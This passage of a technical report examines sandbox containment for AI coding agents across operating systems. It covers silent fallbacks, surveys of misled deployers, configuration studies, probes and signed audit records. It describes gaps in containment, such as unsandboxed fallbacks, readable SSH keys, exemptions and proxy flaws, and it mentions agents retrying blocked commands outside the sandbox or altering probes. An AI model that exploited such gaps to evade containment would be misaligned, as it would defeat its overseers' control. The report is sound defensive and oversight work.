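| Containers that control Docker Engine | Docker Desktop | Windows, macOS and Linux | 9.3 |

A count of Claude Code's advisories would include the one about the settings file but miss both network flaws. A count by operating system would require guessing where to put the first three rows, and would count the Docker flaw once for each system even though its known effect on the host was worse in one Windows set-up. Such counts might also omit Cowork's leak and the failed test environments, because the leak involved a filter that worked as designed and the test failures involved a wrong setting in a private test.

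Severity scores don't solve the problem, because a ranking that added them up would change with the database used. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-25725*, the Croatian entry for the settings-file flaw, gives it 10.0 instead of 7.7, probably because it uses an older version of the scoring system.

Differences in disclosure practice also distort the totals. Guan told Lyons that some vendors issue CVEs while others don't, and considers either approach reasonable as long as the vendor publishes an advisory. A vendor that reports every flaw therefore looks worse in a CVE database than one that fixes flaws quietly and leaves its users less informed.

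The number of advisories also depends on how closely people examine a product. Anthropic published its sandbox runtime's source code so that outsiders could check it. An open sandbox may therefore receive more advisories than a closed one with as many bugs. Popular products also attract more researchers, while a flaw in a rarely used configuration can go unnoticed for years. The advisories don't record how many people used each product on each system, or how long they ran the affected versions.

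Native Windows is the only Claude Code platform where the operating system adds no limits of its own to the agent's commands. Claude Code has no sandbox there, so nobody can report a flaw in one, and a ranking of platforms by fewest sandbox advisories would put native Windows first.

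## Surveys and usage data: how often deployers are misled

Advisories alone can't show how often deployers are misled, because that also depends on what the owners of the affected machines believe.

Take all the deployments whose owner believes that a particular restriction holds, such as "commands cannot reach the internet". The misled share is the fraction of them in which the restriction does not hold:

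misled share = (owner believes it holds, but it doesn't) ÷ (owner believes it holds)

A deployment here is one agent on one machine, and its owner is the developer or administrator who relies on the containment claim. The share of deployments whose owner is misled is a separate figure for each restriction, because an owner can be right about the limits on writes but wrong about the limits on network access.

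Three other quantities are easier to measure than the share of deployers who are misled, and are easy to confuse with it. The share of deployments with no sandbox includes people who know they have none. The share with a weak sandbox includes people who chose it, perhaps because their company blocks the stronger one. The share with a weakness the owner knows about consists of people who have accepted a risk, so they don't count as misled.

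Measuring how often owners are misled about a restriction requires recording both what the owner believes and whether the restriction is enforced on the same machine. Suppose separate studies find that 60% of owners believe a restriction holds and that it is missing from 40% of deployments. The share of believers who are wrong could be anywhere from zero, if every owner without the restriction knows it is missing, to 67% (40 ÷ 60), if all of them believe they have it. No public study has recorded both facts for the same machines, for any agent on any operating system.

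### An invented fleet of 100 machines

In this invented example, a company has 100 machines, of which 50 run macOS, 30 run Linux and 20 run native Windows. Its administrator has turned on Claude Code's sandbox in every machine's settings and changed nothing else. Six of the Linux machines lack bubblewrap, and everything else works.

The sandbox doesn't support native Windows, as the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes, so it starts on the 50 Macs and 24 of the Linux machines. On the other 26 machines, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox, which is its default fallback. The misled share depends on what the administrator believes:

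| The administrator's belief | Machines it covers | Machines where it is false | Misled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands run in a sandbox on every machine | 100 | 26 | 26% |
| Commands run in a sandbox on every Mac and Linux machine | 80 | 6 | 7.5% |
| Commands run in a sandbox on the 74 machines that passed a check | 74 | 0 | 0% |
| Commands cannot read `~/.ssh` on any machine | 100 | 100 | 100% |

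The machines are the same in every row. In the last row, the administrator is wrong even about the 74 machines with a working sandbox, because the sandbox lets commands read `~/.ssh` unless someone adds a rule to block it.

With the fail-closed setting, Claude Code does not start on the 26 machines. The first three beliefs are then true wherever the agent runs, but the fourth is still false on all 74 remaining machines. The setting prevents owners from being wrong about whether the sandbox started, but not about what it restricts.

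The result also depends on whom researchers ask. Suppose the Windows developers all know they have no sandbox, but the administrator doesn't. Under the default setting, researchers would find a misled share of 7.5% if they surveyed the developers and 26% if they asked the administrator.

### The SideKernel survey

Before developing SideKernel, Prasakis ran an online survey to find out what keeps people from using sandboxes. Of the 80 respondents, 68 used AI coding agents. Of these, 26 (38.2%) were using an isolation environment at the time, 7 (10.3%) had stopped using one, and 35 (51.5%) had never used one.

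Prasakis recruited through personal and community contacts, which produced a highly technical sample. A third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity, and most of the others had technical jobs. Prasakis therefore expects sandbox use among the wider public to be well below 38.2% and warns against generalizing from the results.

Of the agent users, 60.3% reported using macOS, 54.4% Linux, 32.4% Windows and 19.1% WSL, and they could select more than one. The published results don't break down sandbox use by operating system, so they can't show whether Windows users, for example, were less likely to have a sandbox. Three of the 33 current and former sandbox users reported difficulty with a mismatch between operating systems, such as a Mac host with a sandbox that runs only Linux.

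The 35 people who had never used an isolation environment could give several reasons:

| Reason | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Had never considered it | 21 |
| Did not know of any good options | 11 |
| Security benefit not worth the effort | 9 |
| Their agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient | 7 |
| Had looked into it, but it seemed too difficult | 4 |

Most of these reasons don't suggest a false belief. Someone who has never considered a sandbox probably isn't relying on one, and someone who finds it too much effort has made a choice. Six of the seven former users also said the benefit had not been worth the effort. The 51.5% is therefore not a good estimate of how many people are misled.

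The seven who relied on their agent's built-in sandbox are the most relevant, because they believed something was protecting them. Whether they were right depends on their product and settings. Codex turns its sandbox on by default, while Claude Code, which 59 of the 68 agent users had used, leaves its own off. Prasakis did not check whether the seven had a working sandbox, so anywhere from none to all seven may have been misled.

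Respondents who said they had never used an isolation environment but relied on a built-in sandbox must not have counted the sandbox as one. Other respondents may have counted it. This is a problem for the 38.2% figure, because the survey may have missed some people whose agents were running in a working sandbox.

Prasakis also did not ask the 26 current users which restrictions they believed were in force, or test whether those beliefs were correct. Twelve of them used Docker Sandboxes and nine used full virtual machines. Someone in either group could have a strong boundary around the agent and still be wrong about which folders the sandbox or virtual machine shares with it.

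### What Anthropic's usage data show about reliance on the sandbox

Anthropic's usage data measure how users respond to permission prompts, not whether a sandbox was running. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of prompts, compared with about 93% in the company's earlier figure.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are probably safe. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom it hired for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after testers had seen 50 or more prompts.

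The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing prompts with a classifier. But the experiment gives a rough idea of what happens when Claude Code's sandbox is missing and the program asks the user instead. If real users behaved like the testers, the prompts would stop about one dangerous command in seven.

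Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports the other well-known figure, an 84% reduction in prompts with the sandbox in use inside Anthropic. If an agent's work would have produced 100 prompts without the sandbox, the user would see 16 with it. At a 93% approval rate, the user would have refused only about six of the 84 missing prompts. This is only an illustration, because the two percentages come from different groups of users and the missing prompts may not be typical. The sandbox replaces a weak check with a firm limit, but the user now depends on that limit for most of what the agent does.

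Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. They may notice an agent deleting the wrong files, but they are less likely to notice a missing network restriction, because an unwanted connection may have no visible effect.

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans have run in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another default. In this mode, a classifier reviews actions and the user sees few prompts. A missing sandbox is therefore harder to notice, because few prompts return to alert the user. The classifier would still block many dangerous commands. In the experiment, it stopped 89% of the commands that the testers saw.

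As of June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which skips nearly all prompts. Some presumably ran in the containers or virtual machines that Anthropic recommends for this mode, so the 25% doesn't measure how many sessions ran without a sandbox or how many deployers were misled.

Anthropic has not published the share of sessions with the sandbox turned on, how often it fails to start, or what users believed when it did not start. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* suggests why many people might leave the sandbox off, calling sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

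### Configuration files on GitHub

Some developers publish their agents' settings along with their code, which lets researchers study thousands of configurations without access to the machines. Three studies have done this.

The security company UpGuard (2026) collected Claude Code's local settings files, which record what a developer allows the agent to do in one project. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) examined repositories that contain at least two kinds of agent component, such as skills and MCP servers. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) covers configuration files for AI agents across 10,008 repositories.

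| Study | What it counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpGuard | Files that let the agent run any Python script without asking | 18,470 settings files | 14.5% |
| UpGuard | Files that let it use `curl` with any address | 18,470 settings files | 21.3% |
| UpGuard | Files with any rule that forbids an action | 18,470 settings files | 1.1% |
| Kapner and colleagues | Setups whose settings allow a broad range of commands | 2,660 setups | 2.5% |
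| Kapner and colleagues | The same, among setups with hooks or settings files | 533 setups | 12.6% |
| *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* | Files that declare explicit permissions | 6,145 configuration files | 0.5% |

These percentages don't measure the share of machines without a sandbox. A rule that allows a command removes a prompt but leaves a working sandbox in place. A file that sets no permissions may belong to a developer who set them for the whole machine or whose company manages them centrally.

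The results also differ partly because the sources counted different things. UpGuard looked at personal files that developers normally keep out of shared repositories. Claude Code saves a rule in these files whenever a user chooses not to be asked again. Kapner and colleagues counted whole repositories, many of which have no settings file. Anthropic's data on active users of its command-line program point to higher numbers. In June 2026, 49.5% of these users had manually created a rule allowing some shell commands, and most of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

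UpGuard's count of files with prohibitions is relevant to the credential clause because at most 1.1% of the files could contain a deny rule that protects private keys. This suggests that few people add such prohibitions project by project. The count doesn't show how many developers left their keys readable, because they may have put the rule in another settings file.

UpGuard could probably have used the same files to count how often developers turned on the sandbox. When a developer turns it on in Claude Code's `/sandbox` panel, Claude Code saves that choice in the project's local settings file, the type that UpGuard collected. UpGuard did not report this count. Even that number would only measure how often developers asked for the sandbox, because readers can't tell from a file on GitHub whether bubblewrap was installed on the developer's laptop.

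Reading a configuration file correctly also takes knowledge of the product. UpGuard found that 29% of files allowed the `find` command with any arguments, and treated this as dangerous because `find` can run other programs. Kapner and colleagues initially made the same assumption. They removed 62 findings after learning from Anthropic's documentation that this kind of rule doesn't approve the forms of `find` that run programs or delete files. Their automated check had missed the mistake because it was based on the same assumption.

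A configuration file's effect can also change between versions of the software. A project's settings could once put Claude Code in bypass mode, but the program has ignored that instruction since version 2.1.257. A researcher who counted such files would therefore overstate the risk on newer installations. Configuration files may also lag behind the software. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, 58% of the files had only one commit and so had never been revised. Many were only a few months old, though, so their owners may not have had a reason to change them yet.

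Kapner and colleagues distinguish between whether a setting is present, what its documentation says it does, and what it does in a real deployment. They measured only how often the settings appear, and they state that they did not measure users' expectations. Their study therefore can't be used to estimate the share of deployers who are misled, which requires knowing both what deployers expect a setting to do and what it does.

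### Bug reports and support forums

Issue trackers record problems that occur on real machines, including those specific to one operating system. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) classified 3,864 bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI that the makers had closed by 12 December 2025. It attributed 154 bugs (4.0%) to restrictions of the operating system or platform and 160 (4.1%) to permissions and security. In 48 of those 160, the platform's security restrictions had blocked an action.

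Zhang and colleagues did not count sandbox failures separately, and their denominator is bug reports rather than machines. They also removed reports they traced to users' own configuration errors. That makes sense in a study of software defects, but it may have excluded cases that matter a great deal for estimating the share of deployers who are misled, such as a developer who never installed bubblewrap.

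People are also much more likely to report a sandbox that stops their work than one that is silently missing. In May 2026, users of Cursor's forum reported a Linux sandbox that could not start on a machine with Ubuntu's restriction on user namespaces, and another that failed with the zsh shell on macOS 26. A developer whose agent ran without a sandbox would have seen no failure to report, so even a complete count of forum threads would miss many of the people who were misled.

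Public fleet data could avoid this bias, but no company appears to have published how many of its machines have a sandbox that is turned off, unavailable or running in a weaker mode.

### Evidence about what people believe

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a follow-up survey, found that software practitioners often understand agents mainly through what they can see. How closely they watch an agent depends partly on how much they trust it and how tired they are. A missing sandbox often looks the same as a working one, so it is plausible that containment weakens without practitioners noticing, but the study doesn't show how often this happens.

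According to the University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code, the most common mistake is assuming that the built-in sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. The guide gives no count, so "most common" may reflect only the IT staff's experience. The mistake is easy to understand because the word "sandbox" suggests a boundary around the whole agent.

Other mistakes can start with a correct observation. When a developer turns on the sandbox through the `/sandbox` panel, it is on only for that project, and turning it on everywhere requires changing the user settings. A developer who sees that the sandbox is on but doesn't know this could start work in a second project and believe the agent is still sandboxed.

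The version number can mislead people too. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* announced a macOS sandbox as available in version 2.0, but at first only for individual plans. A company on a Team plan could have installed version 2.0 on macOS and still not had the sandbox.

### How a study could measure the misled share

Researchers would need a random sample of machines on which people use agents. They would ask each owner which restrictions hold, then test those restrictions with harmless probes on the same machine. The question must come first because an owner who has seen the results can no longer report what they believed before.

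By testing about 385 deployments whose owners believe a given restriction is in force, researchers could estimate the share of owners who are wrong to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. To compare macOS, Linux and Windows with the same precision, they would need about 385 such deployments on each. Making the sample representative would be harder than reaching that number, since companies may not let outsiders test their machines and people who volunteer probably know more about sandboxes than most.

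Vendors could get a useful approximation with less effort. Claude Code can detect whether the user has turned on the sandbox and whether the required packages are present, so Anthropic could publish the share of sessions in which the sandbox was turned on but did not start. In the invented fleet, that share would be 26% if every machine ran the same number of sessions. This measure would be close to the misled share for the belief "my commands run in a sandbox", as long as most people who turn on the sandbox assume that it works. It would not count owners whose sandbox works but who wrongly believe that it hides their SSH keys.

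## How platform-dependent guarantees can be documented and verified

Administrators need to know whether a restriction holds on particular machines more than they need usage data showing how common false beliefs about sandboxes are. They therefore need an accurate statement of what the restriction depends on and a way to check that the restriction holds on each host.

### Documentation that states what is missing

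Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, complained in May 2026 that sandboxing products are "rarely thoroughly documented", which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. He made an exception for Anthropic's overview of its own sandboxes, which names the mechanism behind each product and describes risks the company missed. That openness persuaded him to try Anthropic's open-source sandbox runtime.

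The threat model for Codewhale includes something unusual, a list of protections that nobody may attribute to the Windows version. Codewhale's source code contains the outline of a future Windows helper that would clean up leftover processes, but the program doesn't use it yet. According to the threat model, nobody may describe this helper as

- limiting which files a command can write;
- blocking the network;
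- isolating the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings;
- using restricted tokens or AppContainer.

Without the list, someone browsing the source code could find the helper, or an unused seccomp module for Linux, and wrongly conclude that Codewhale confines commands with it. The threat model states, "Source-only sandbox code is not evidence that a command was restricted."

Readers of a list of missing protections may assume that the product provides every protection not listed. Codewhale reduces this risk by also stating what the program reports on each system, which is `none` on Windows.

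Zed warns about its weaker Windows sandbox near the top of its documentation and explains the problem further down. It also names the parts of the editor that the sandbox doesn't cover, including extensions, ordinary terminal tabs and agents from other makers. The program itself shows a warning only to people who give the agent write access to the Windows drive, which helps because users tend to ignore warnings that appear too often.

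A table of mechanisms is a shorter format. Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox*, the guide to an experimental sandbox for the company's coding agent, has one that lists `sandbox-exec` for macOS, bubblewrap for Linux and restricted tokens for Windows, along with the packages each one needs. The table helps an administrator prepare a machine, but a mechanism's name doesn't show which restrictions it enforces. For example, Codex's unelevated Windows sandbox also uses a restricted token, but its network limits are only advisory.

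Documentation should also give the date and conditions for each guarantee. An earlier edition of Anthropic's sandbox guide stated that sandboxed commands in WSL2 cannot start Windows programs. The current edition says this depends on an optional filter. A company that copied the earlier sentence into its security policy would overstate the protection on every machine without the filter. The earlier edition also said that a warning appears when the sandbox can't start, while the current one says only that commands run without the sandbox. Readers can't tell whether the program changed or just the wording, so an administrator who depends on that warning has to test for it.

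### A sample record for one restriction

A record with the same fields for every host makes such gaps easier to see. Suppose a company wants Claude Code's shell commands to contact only the company's package registry. The company requires the sandbox on its Macs and Linux laptops, with a strict list of approved network hosts and no retries outside the sandbox. Its Windows developers work without a sandbox for now. The tests in this sample record are invented, but the other entries follow Anthropic's documentation.

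| | MacBook | Ubuntu 24.04 laptop | Windows 11 laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction in force | Yes | Yes | No |
| Resource out of reach | Every outside host except the registry | Every outside host except the registry | None |
| Threat | Mistakes and injected instructions, but not kernel exploits or uploads to the registry | The same as on the MacBook | None |
| Mechanism | Seatbelt and a proxy | bubblewrap and a proxy | None |
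| Minimum version | Claude Code 2.1.285 | Claude Code 2.1.285, with bubblewrap, socat and an AppArmor profile | No version has a sandbox |
| Coverage | Shell commands and the processes they start, except commands that the developer exempts | The same as on the MacBook | None |
| Fallback | Claude Code doesn't start | Claude Code doesn't start | Commands always run without a sandbox |
| Who is notified | The developer, at startup | The developer, at startup | Nobody, unless the administrator sends out this record |
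| Last test | 1 December 2026: the unapproved test server received nothing | 1 December 2026: the unapproved test server received nothing | 1 December 2026: the unapproved test server received a connection |

The minimum version is 2.1.285 because earlier versions let a downloaded project's settings loosen more of the sandbox that the administrator required. Without the Windows column, a reader could assume that the restriction applies on Windows too. The coverage row prevents a similar mistake, because Claude Code's web tool and local MCP servers can still contact other hosts, even on the two laptops that passed the test.

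The main drawback is upkeep. The reference policy has three clauses, so a vendor that supports macOS, Linux, WSL2 and native Windows would need 12 such columns and would have to review them with each release. Automated tests could fill in the last row, but people would still have to check the rest. An outdated record can be worse than none because it looks authoritative, although the test date lets readers judge its age.

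A list of gaps could also help attackers. This is a weak reason to hide how a product works, since anyone can install the product and study it, but a better reason for a company to keep its list of laptops without a sandbox private.

### Precedents in Bazel and Nix

Build tools, which turn source code into programs, face the same choice when a host can't provide a sandbox. Bazel, for example, uses a sandbox mainly to ensure that a build depends only on the files its developers have declared. Its Linux sandbox usually can't start inside an ordinary Docker container, so Bazel switches to a weaker sandbox made of links to the original files, or runs the build without one.

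Bazel's documentation openly calls this a "silent fallback" and gives two ways to prevent it:

- `--spawn_strategy=sandboxed` stops Bazel from running a step with no sandbox, but still allows the weaker one.
- `--spawn_strategy=linux-sandbox` demands a particular mechanism and stops the build at the start if the host doesn't support it.

The difference would matter for the reference policy's write clause, because the weaker sandbox doesn't stop a process from changing files elsewhere on the machine. In Codex on Windows, a general option to "require a sandbox" would likewise accept the weaker, unelevated design, so an administrator who needs the network clause has to require the elevated design by name. But naming a mechanism ties the configuration to one operating system, so a company with more than one operating system needs several configurations.

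The package manager Nix sandboxes builds by default on Linux but not on other systems. Its setting `sandbox-fallback`, also on by default, turns the sandbox off when the kernel doesn't allow it. According to the change history of Lix, a fork of Nix, the developers added this setting to avoid hard errors in awkward places, especially during the first installation.

That is a fair objection to failing closed, because people who see only an error message when they first try a program may give up on it. But an agent's installer could finish with a warning that the sandbox is unavailable, and the agent itself could still refuse to run unattended until someone fixes the sandbox. A missing sandbox also matters less for Nix, which uses it largely to catch undeclared dependencies, than for an agent, whose user may rely on it to protect credentials.

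### Checking the settings

An administrator can check a restriction by reading the settings, reading the status the software reports, running harmless probes inside the sandbox, or asking an independent reviewer. The later methods take more work but can find problems that the earlier ones miss.

Before reading any settings, the tester should find out which system the agent runs on. A developer may believe an editor is connected to WSL when its terminal is a Windows shell. OpenAI suggests running `echo $WSL_DISTRO_NAME`, which prints the name of the Linux distribution if the terminal is inside WSL.

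The next step is to read the combined settings. Claude Code can merge lists from the user's, project's and administrator's files, so no single file shows the whole policy. According to Anthropic, the Config tab of the `/sandbox` panel shows the combined sandbox settings, and `/status` lists the sources the session loaded.

Correct settings don't prove that the sandbox started. Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime can also start without the user's settings. If its usual settings file doesn't exist, it applies built-in defaults that block the network and most writes, but any rule the user wrote to hide `~/.ssh` has no effect. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore advises users, "Don't take a clean start as proof your settings loaded." If the file exists but is empty or invalid, the runtime doesn't start.

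### Reading the reported status

Many programs can report whether a sandbox is available. On a Mac, Codewhale runs a minimal Seatbelt profile and reports `macos-seatbelt` only if that works. The command `codewhale doctor --json` outputs the result as JSON, so a script can collect it from every machine in a company.

An administrator can learn from this that the mechanism is available, but not that Codewhale used it for a given command. Some policies bypass the sandbox, and a container's restrictions can stop the sandbox from starting even after the check has passed. The bubblewrap test command in Zed's documentation has a similar limit. It starts bubblewrap and prints "working", which confirms that the host supports bubblewrap but doesn't test any of Zed's own rules.

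A good status report also includes the reason a feature is missing. The Landlock library for Rust distinguishes a kernel built without Landlock, which has to be replaced, from one with Landlock switched off, which needs only a change to the machine's startup settings. The library also reports when the kernel supports a newer version of Landlock than the library does, and continues to use the newest version it supports.

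Zed's users can point at a padlock icon to see the sandbox's current state, including any extra access they have granted. This is convenient for the developer, but it doesn't help an administrator responsible for 500 other machines.

### Running harmless probes

A probe tries a forbidden action with harmless data and checks that the sandbox blocks it. Anthropic publishes a short probe for Claude Code. The user asks Claude to run several commands, one of which tries to create an empty file called `sandbox-probe` in the home folder. If the sandbox is working and the home folder isn't on the list of writable places, the command fails. If Claude then asks to retry it outside the sandbox, the user should decline, because the retry would create the file without testing the sandbox.

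The test doesn't work if the user types the command at Claude Code's `!` prompt, which runs shell commands directly. The sandbox is meant to confine the commands that Claude runs, so a typed command normally has the user's full access and would create the file even on a machine with a working sandbox. Before version 2.1.260, however, strict sandbox mode also confined typed commands. A company that wrote its test instructions for an older version could now get false alarms on every machine.

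The typed command is still useful as a comparison because, as Codewhale's threat model points out, a general message such as "Permission denied" doesn't prove that the sandbox blocked anything. If the typed command creates the file but the same command fails when Claude runs it, the folder's ordinary permissions can't be the reason.

The correct result of a containment test can depend on the operating system. To check that Claude Code masks a GitHub credential file, Anthropic has the user ask Claude to display the file. On Linux and in WSL2, the command should succeed and show a placeholder, but on macOS it should fail. A tester who expected it to fail everywhere would wrongly report that masking was broken on Linux.

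Network probes need similar care because Claude Code limits network access with both a proxy that checks host names and an operating system rule that blocks every other route. A program that uses the proxy tests only the host name check. If it asks for an unapproved host, the user sees an approval prompt or the proxy refuses the request. Testing the operating system's rule requires a program that ignores the proxy. Such a program typically fails with "Operation not permitted" on macOS or "Network is unreachable" on Linux. A tester who uses only `curl`, which obeys the proxy settings, could therefore miss a failure of the operating system's rule.

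A model asked to run the probe may decline or change the command, which makes the result less certain. *Codex CLI codex sandbox Subcommand* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a Codex subcommand that avoids this problem by running commands under the agent's restrictions without calling the model. For example, `codex sandbox macos -- npm test` runs a project's tests this way. A script could use the subcommand to run the same probes on every machine.

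Such a script tests the sandbox separately from the agent. It doesn't show whether a real session uses the same settings, or what the agent can do with tools that run outside the sandbox. The tester should also record which mechanism Codex used, because the sources differ. Vaughan's article, which covers version 0.137, names Landlock for Linux, while OpenAI's documentation describes bubblewrap.

Probes can miss failures the tester didn't think to look for, such as Claude Code's past flaw with an empty list of approved hosts. A simple probe also imitates an agent's mistake better than it imitates a skilled attacker, who would keep looking for cases the tester missed.

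### Independent review

An outside reviewer can compare a vendor's claims with its code and look for platform dependencies that the vendor hasn't documented. For example, Weissman and colleagues tested Firecracker and found that some leaks depended on a host setting that AWS's guidance didn't mention. AWS's customers would have had little reason to test that setting themselves.

A review can also correct the documentation. Ghosh reports that Tracekit Box went through three rounds of independent review before its release, followed by passes that checked each claim in the documentation against the code. These passes led to corrected claims and to new tests for three guarantees that had none.

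Reviews are expensive, and each one covers a particular version and configuration. A reviewer who examines a product's Seatbelt profile learns little about its bubblewrap sandbox. A buyer should therefore ask which operating systems the reviewers used, whether they tested the fallback, and whether the vendor limited what they could examine. Small projects that can't pay for a review can still publish their probes so that outsiders can repeat them on other hosts.

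### When to repeat a check

A passed test can become outdated when the agent changes. Before version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to any approved host name, even one that resolved to an address on the developer's own machine. Newer versions normally refuse such local addresses, so a probe of local services could give different results before and after the update even if the policy stayed the same.

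Updates can also make a sandbox stricter on only one system. The troubleshooting guide for Apache Magpie, an open-source project, gives an example involving the SSH agent, the program that holds the user's keys. On macOS, a sandboxed command that uses the agent needs permission to access its socket. On Linux, that permission is no longer enough, because recent versions of Claude Code refuse such connections before checking the socket's path. A developer whose `git push` suddenly fails may exempt the command from the sandbox, so repeating the tests can be as important after an update that tightens the rules as after one that loosens them.

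The same goes for operating system updates, since they can change both the available Landlock features and the rules for user namespaces. Policy changes need a new test even when they look stricter, as the flaw with the empty host list showed. The tester also has to know when a change takes effect. Claude Code applies edits to its file rules from the next command onward, but it checks for missing packages only at startup, so a developer who installs bubblewrap has to restart Claude Code before testing again.

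Moving to another host requires the full set of tests. That includes moves that don't look like a change of computer, such as opening the same project in a container or moving it from WSL's own disk to the Windows drive.

Frequent testing doesn't have to take long. Tracekit Box's developers run 13 checks on a real virtual machine after every change to the code. In one run that Ghosh reports, the checks took 28.5 seconds, including downloading the system image and starting the machine. But they run on GitHub's servers, so they can catch a mistake in the code but not a missing package on a customer's laptop. A company could run a smaller set of checks on each laptop whenever the agent or the operating system changes. Someone would have to investigate the failures, and security software may flag the checks as attacks.

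### Requiring the sandbox across a fleet

A company can also configure its agents to stop when the sandbox is unavailable. For Claude Code, Anthropic recommends three settings that an administrator can deliver to every developer:

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| `enabled: true` | Turns the sandbox on |
| `failIfUnavailable: true` | Stops Claude Code at startup if the sandbox can't run |
| `allowUnsandboxedCommands: false` | Prevents Claude from retrying a failed command outside the sandbox |

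On native Windows, where Claude Code has no sandbox, the second setting stops the program on every machine. Linux users who lack bubblewrap can install it, but the company has to either exempt Windows users from the settings or move them into WSL2 or a container, which are the two options Anthropic gives.

To exempt Windows users, the company has to send the settings only to Macs and Linux machines, through device management software or a settings file on each computer. It can't use Anthropic's server-managed settings for this, because they apply to every user in the organisation. Moving the Windows users instead keeps the claim the same for everyone but gives those developers an unfamiliar environment.

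A company that relies on a container also has to enforce its use. It can add a dev container, a ready-made development environment, to each project, but Claude Code doesn't require developers to use it. Anthropic calls this "a convention rather than an enforcement boundary" and advises companies to block Claude Code from running outside the container with their own device management tools. The built-in shell sandbox is the only form of isolation that Claude Code can enforce by itself.

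Even the three settings leave developers some freedom. Developers can't override an on-off option that an administrator sets, but Claude Code merges lists, so they can add entries to the administrator's list unless a separate lock prevents it. Locks exist for approved hosts and readable paths, but not for extra writable folders or for the list of commands that run outside the sandbox. A developer can therefore use their personal settings to exempt a command from the sandbox, even though the administrator requires it. The company can truthfully say that Claude Code won't start without a sandbox, but not that every command runs inside it.

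This freedom is useful because some tools, including Docker, don't work in the sandbox. A company that removed every exemption would stop some of its developers from doing their work. It could instead collect the exemptions from each machine and add them to the coverage row of its record.

A company can also lose a day's work if it suddenly requires confinement when many machines lack a necessary package. It is safer to collect status reports first, repair the machines that fail, and only then turn on the setting. Until the repairs are done, agents on those machines still run unconfined, so unattended sessions should wait.

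### What a signed record proves

A company may have to convince a customer or an auditor that it confined an agent. The company's own logs are weak evidence because it could have edited them. Tracekit Box is meant to solve this problem by signing a record of everything that crosses the sandbox's boundary.

Ghosh's system runs the agent in a virtual machine without a network card. Suppose the agent wants to download a package. The process works as follows:

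1. The request goes to a program on the host, the only route out of the virtual machine.
2. That program asks a separate signing program whether to allow the connection.
3. The signing program decides and signs a record of its decision with a key that the agent can't reach.
4. Each record includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so a later change would break the chain.
5. When the job ends, the user exports the records as a file that anyone can verify offline.

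A demonstration run produced 102 records covering seven commands and 39 connections. The records also show that the system refused a connection to an unapproved host. This is better evidence for a third party than a statement that the sandbox was on, because it shows the restriction being applied during a particular job.

The verification proves that nobody changed the records after the program signed them. It doesn't prove that they were true in the first place, which depends on who had access to the signing key:

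| Where the signing program runs | Who could sign a false record |
|---|---|
| Under the same user account as the sandbox software | Any program running under that account |
| Under its own account on the same machine | The machine's administrator, or anyone who controls that account |
| In an automated job on GitHub | The job itself |

A witness, a program on another machine that countersigns the records at intervals, would detect any later attempt to rewrite the records it had countersigned. But all the runs Ghosh reports used the first arrangement and had no witness. A customer who received one of these files could tell that it was intact but not whose machine had produced it.

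The customer would also have to trust that the agent ran inside the virtual machine. One record describes the sandbox's settings, including the approved hosts, but Ghosh acknowledges that the record can't prove those settings were in force. The exported file contains only a fingerprint of that description, so the customer would need the settings themselves from the company to learn which hosts were approved.

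A bug on the host can also make a correctly signed record false. While testing the system with malformed input, Ghosh found a flaw in the proxy that could have sent a secret to one destination while the record listed another. Ghosh has fixed the flaw, but it shows why systems with signed records still need tests and reviews.

The records also leave out what happens inside the virtual machine. If the agent starts a script that runs 100 commands, the records contain one entry for the script and others only for actions that cross the boundary. They also don't include the data the agent sends to an approved host over an ordinary encrypted connection.

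Signed records depend on the platform too. Tracekit Box needs Linux with KVM and won't start without it. Mac users can run it inside a Linux virtual machine, but it has no native Windows version. A company that uses several operating systems could therefore give its auditor signed records for some agents and only ordinary logs for others.

If the signing program fails, the system also refuses every later command and connection, so work stops. Ghosh has not measured how much the signing slows an agent down. These drawbacks may be acceptable to a company that runs agents on its customers' code, but a company that only wants to check its own laptops would probably learn more from simple probes.

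### Platform-specific guidance

Official guidance on AI agents, from bodies such as the US standards agency NIST or the UK AI Security Institute, can help with this problem only if it covers each platform separately. Even Codex's weaker Windows sandbox would satisfy a rule that "agents must run in a sandbox". A more useful rule would require the vendor to state, for each operating system, whether a command can contact an unapproved host, what mechanism prevents this, and what happens when that mechanism is unavailable.

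Local guidance also needs platform-specific detail. The University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code includes an example settings file that staff can copy. The sandbox settings in a file like this have no effect on native Windows, so staff on that platform need separate instructions.

Formal requirements would be hardest on small open-source projects, whose maintainers may not own every kind of machine they support. A reasonable compromise is to require evidence only for the restrictions a product advertises on a given system, and let maintainers mark the others "not tested".
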